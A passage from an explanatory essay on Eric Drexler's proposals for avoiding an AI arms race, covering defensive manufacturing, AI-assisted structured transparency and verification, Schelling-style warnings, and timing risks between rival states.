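He gives more of the argument in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (December 2024). He expects AI to let countries design and build complex systems extremely quickly. They could keep competing for now while their analysts plan a "late pivot", in which the countries would switch together to producing defensive weapons on an enormous scale. He thinks arms manufacturers and intelligence agencies would have less reason to object to this than to disarmament, because they would still have plenty to do.

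The defences Drexler proposes don't have to be better than the weapons they face, because there would be far more of them. But a country a hundred times as rich as its neighbour could build a hundred missiles for every interceptor the neighbour built. That wealth is harmless only if the neighbour can verify that the richer country is building defences, so most of the proposal depends on verification.

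Drexler's answer is "structured transparency", which he explains in *Security without Dystopia* (July 2024). Countries would reveal agreed facts and keep the rest secret. For example, an AI system might examine everything inside a military factory but be able to report only whether the factory was making forbidden weapons. The countries could limit how many questions inspectors asked, or require several parties to approve a more intrusive search.

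Rivals have accepted similar arrangements before. Drexler notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to surveillance flights and on-site inspections, and exposed their missile silos to each other's satellites. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that rival powers also cooperated to maintain the system that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. But such arrangements can end. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which governed the flights, in 2020, and Russia left the following year.

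AI would probably be harder to inspect than missiles. A missile silo stays in place, but someone can copy a model onto other computers, and the same robots can switch from making interceptors to making attack drones. Drexler acknowledges that large verification systems would be complex and might fail or come under attack, and that people who distrust one another would have to trust them. He hopes that countries can start with imperfect checks and use AI to improve them.

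### Pressure and timing

Drexler doesn't expect governments to adopt this plan just because someone explains it to them. Armies and ministries are organised to win, and each side will fear that the other is using talks to get ahead. He therefore suggests that a government which understands the plan should pressure one that doesn't.

Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, while a warning describes what will follow from the situation anyway, such as the danger that an unrestrained arms race will destroy both countries. Warnings may be less provocative, but the country receiving one has to work out whether it is really a threat. Drexler observes that when the future is so uncertain, building up arms for deterrence looks the same as seeking superiority. A chip embargo meant to bring China to the negotiating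 table would look to Beijing much like one meant to keep China weak.

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler lists things governments don't know, such as how fast AI will advance, what their rivals have built in secret, and whether spies have already got into their own systems. In 2023, American officials discovered that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical US infrastructure for years. A government that takes such surprises seriously can't be confident of winning the AI race.

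This uncertainty may not last. Drexler warns that if one side became confident of winning, the other might take extreme steps to stop it. He imagines a nuclear explosion high above the sea, which could wreck data centres for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that its rival would respond in kind but not escalate. So governments need to make a deal before it is clear who will win.

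His own forecast makes the timing worse. He expects AI to produce secure software first, then tools for structured transparency, then enormous manufacturing capacity. Mass deployment of defences comes last because it depends on the other three. If he is right, countries will be able to make weapons in vast numbers before they have the defences that are supposed to make unequal wealth safe. He thinks AI could shorten the sequence to years or even months. During that time, an agreement to share the wealth would have to rely on ordinary promises and whatever inspections the two sides had managed to set up.
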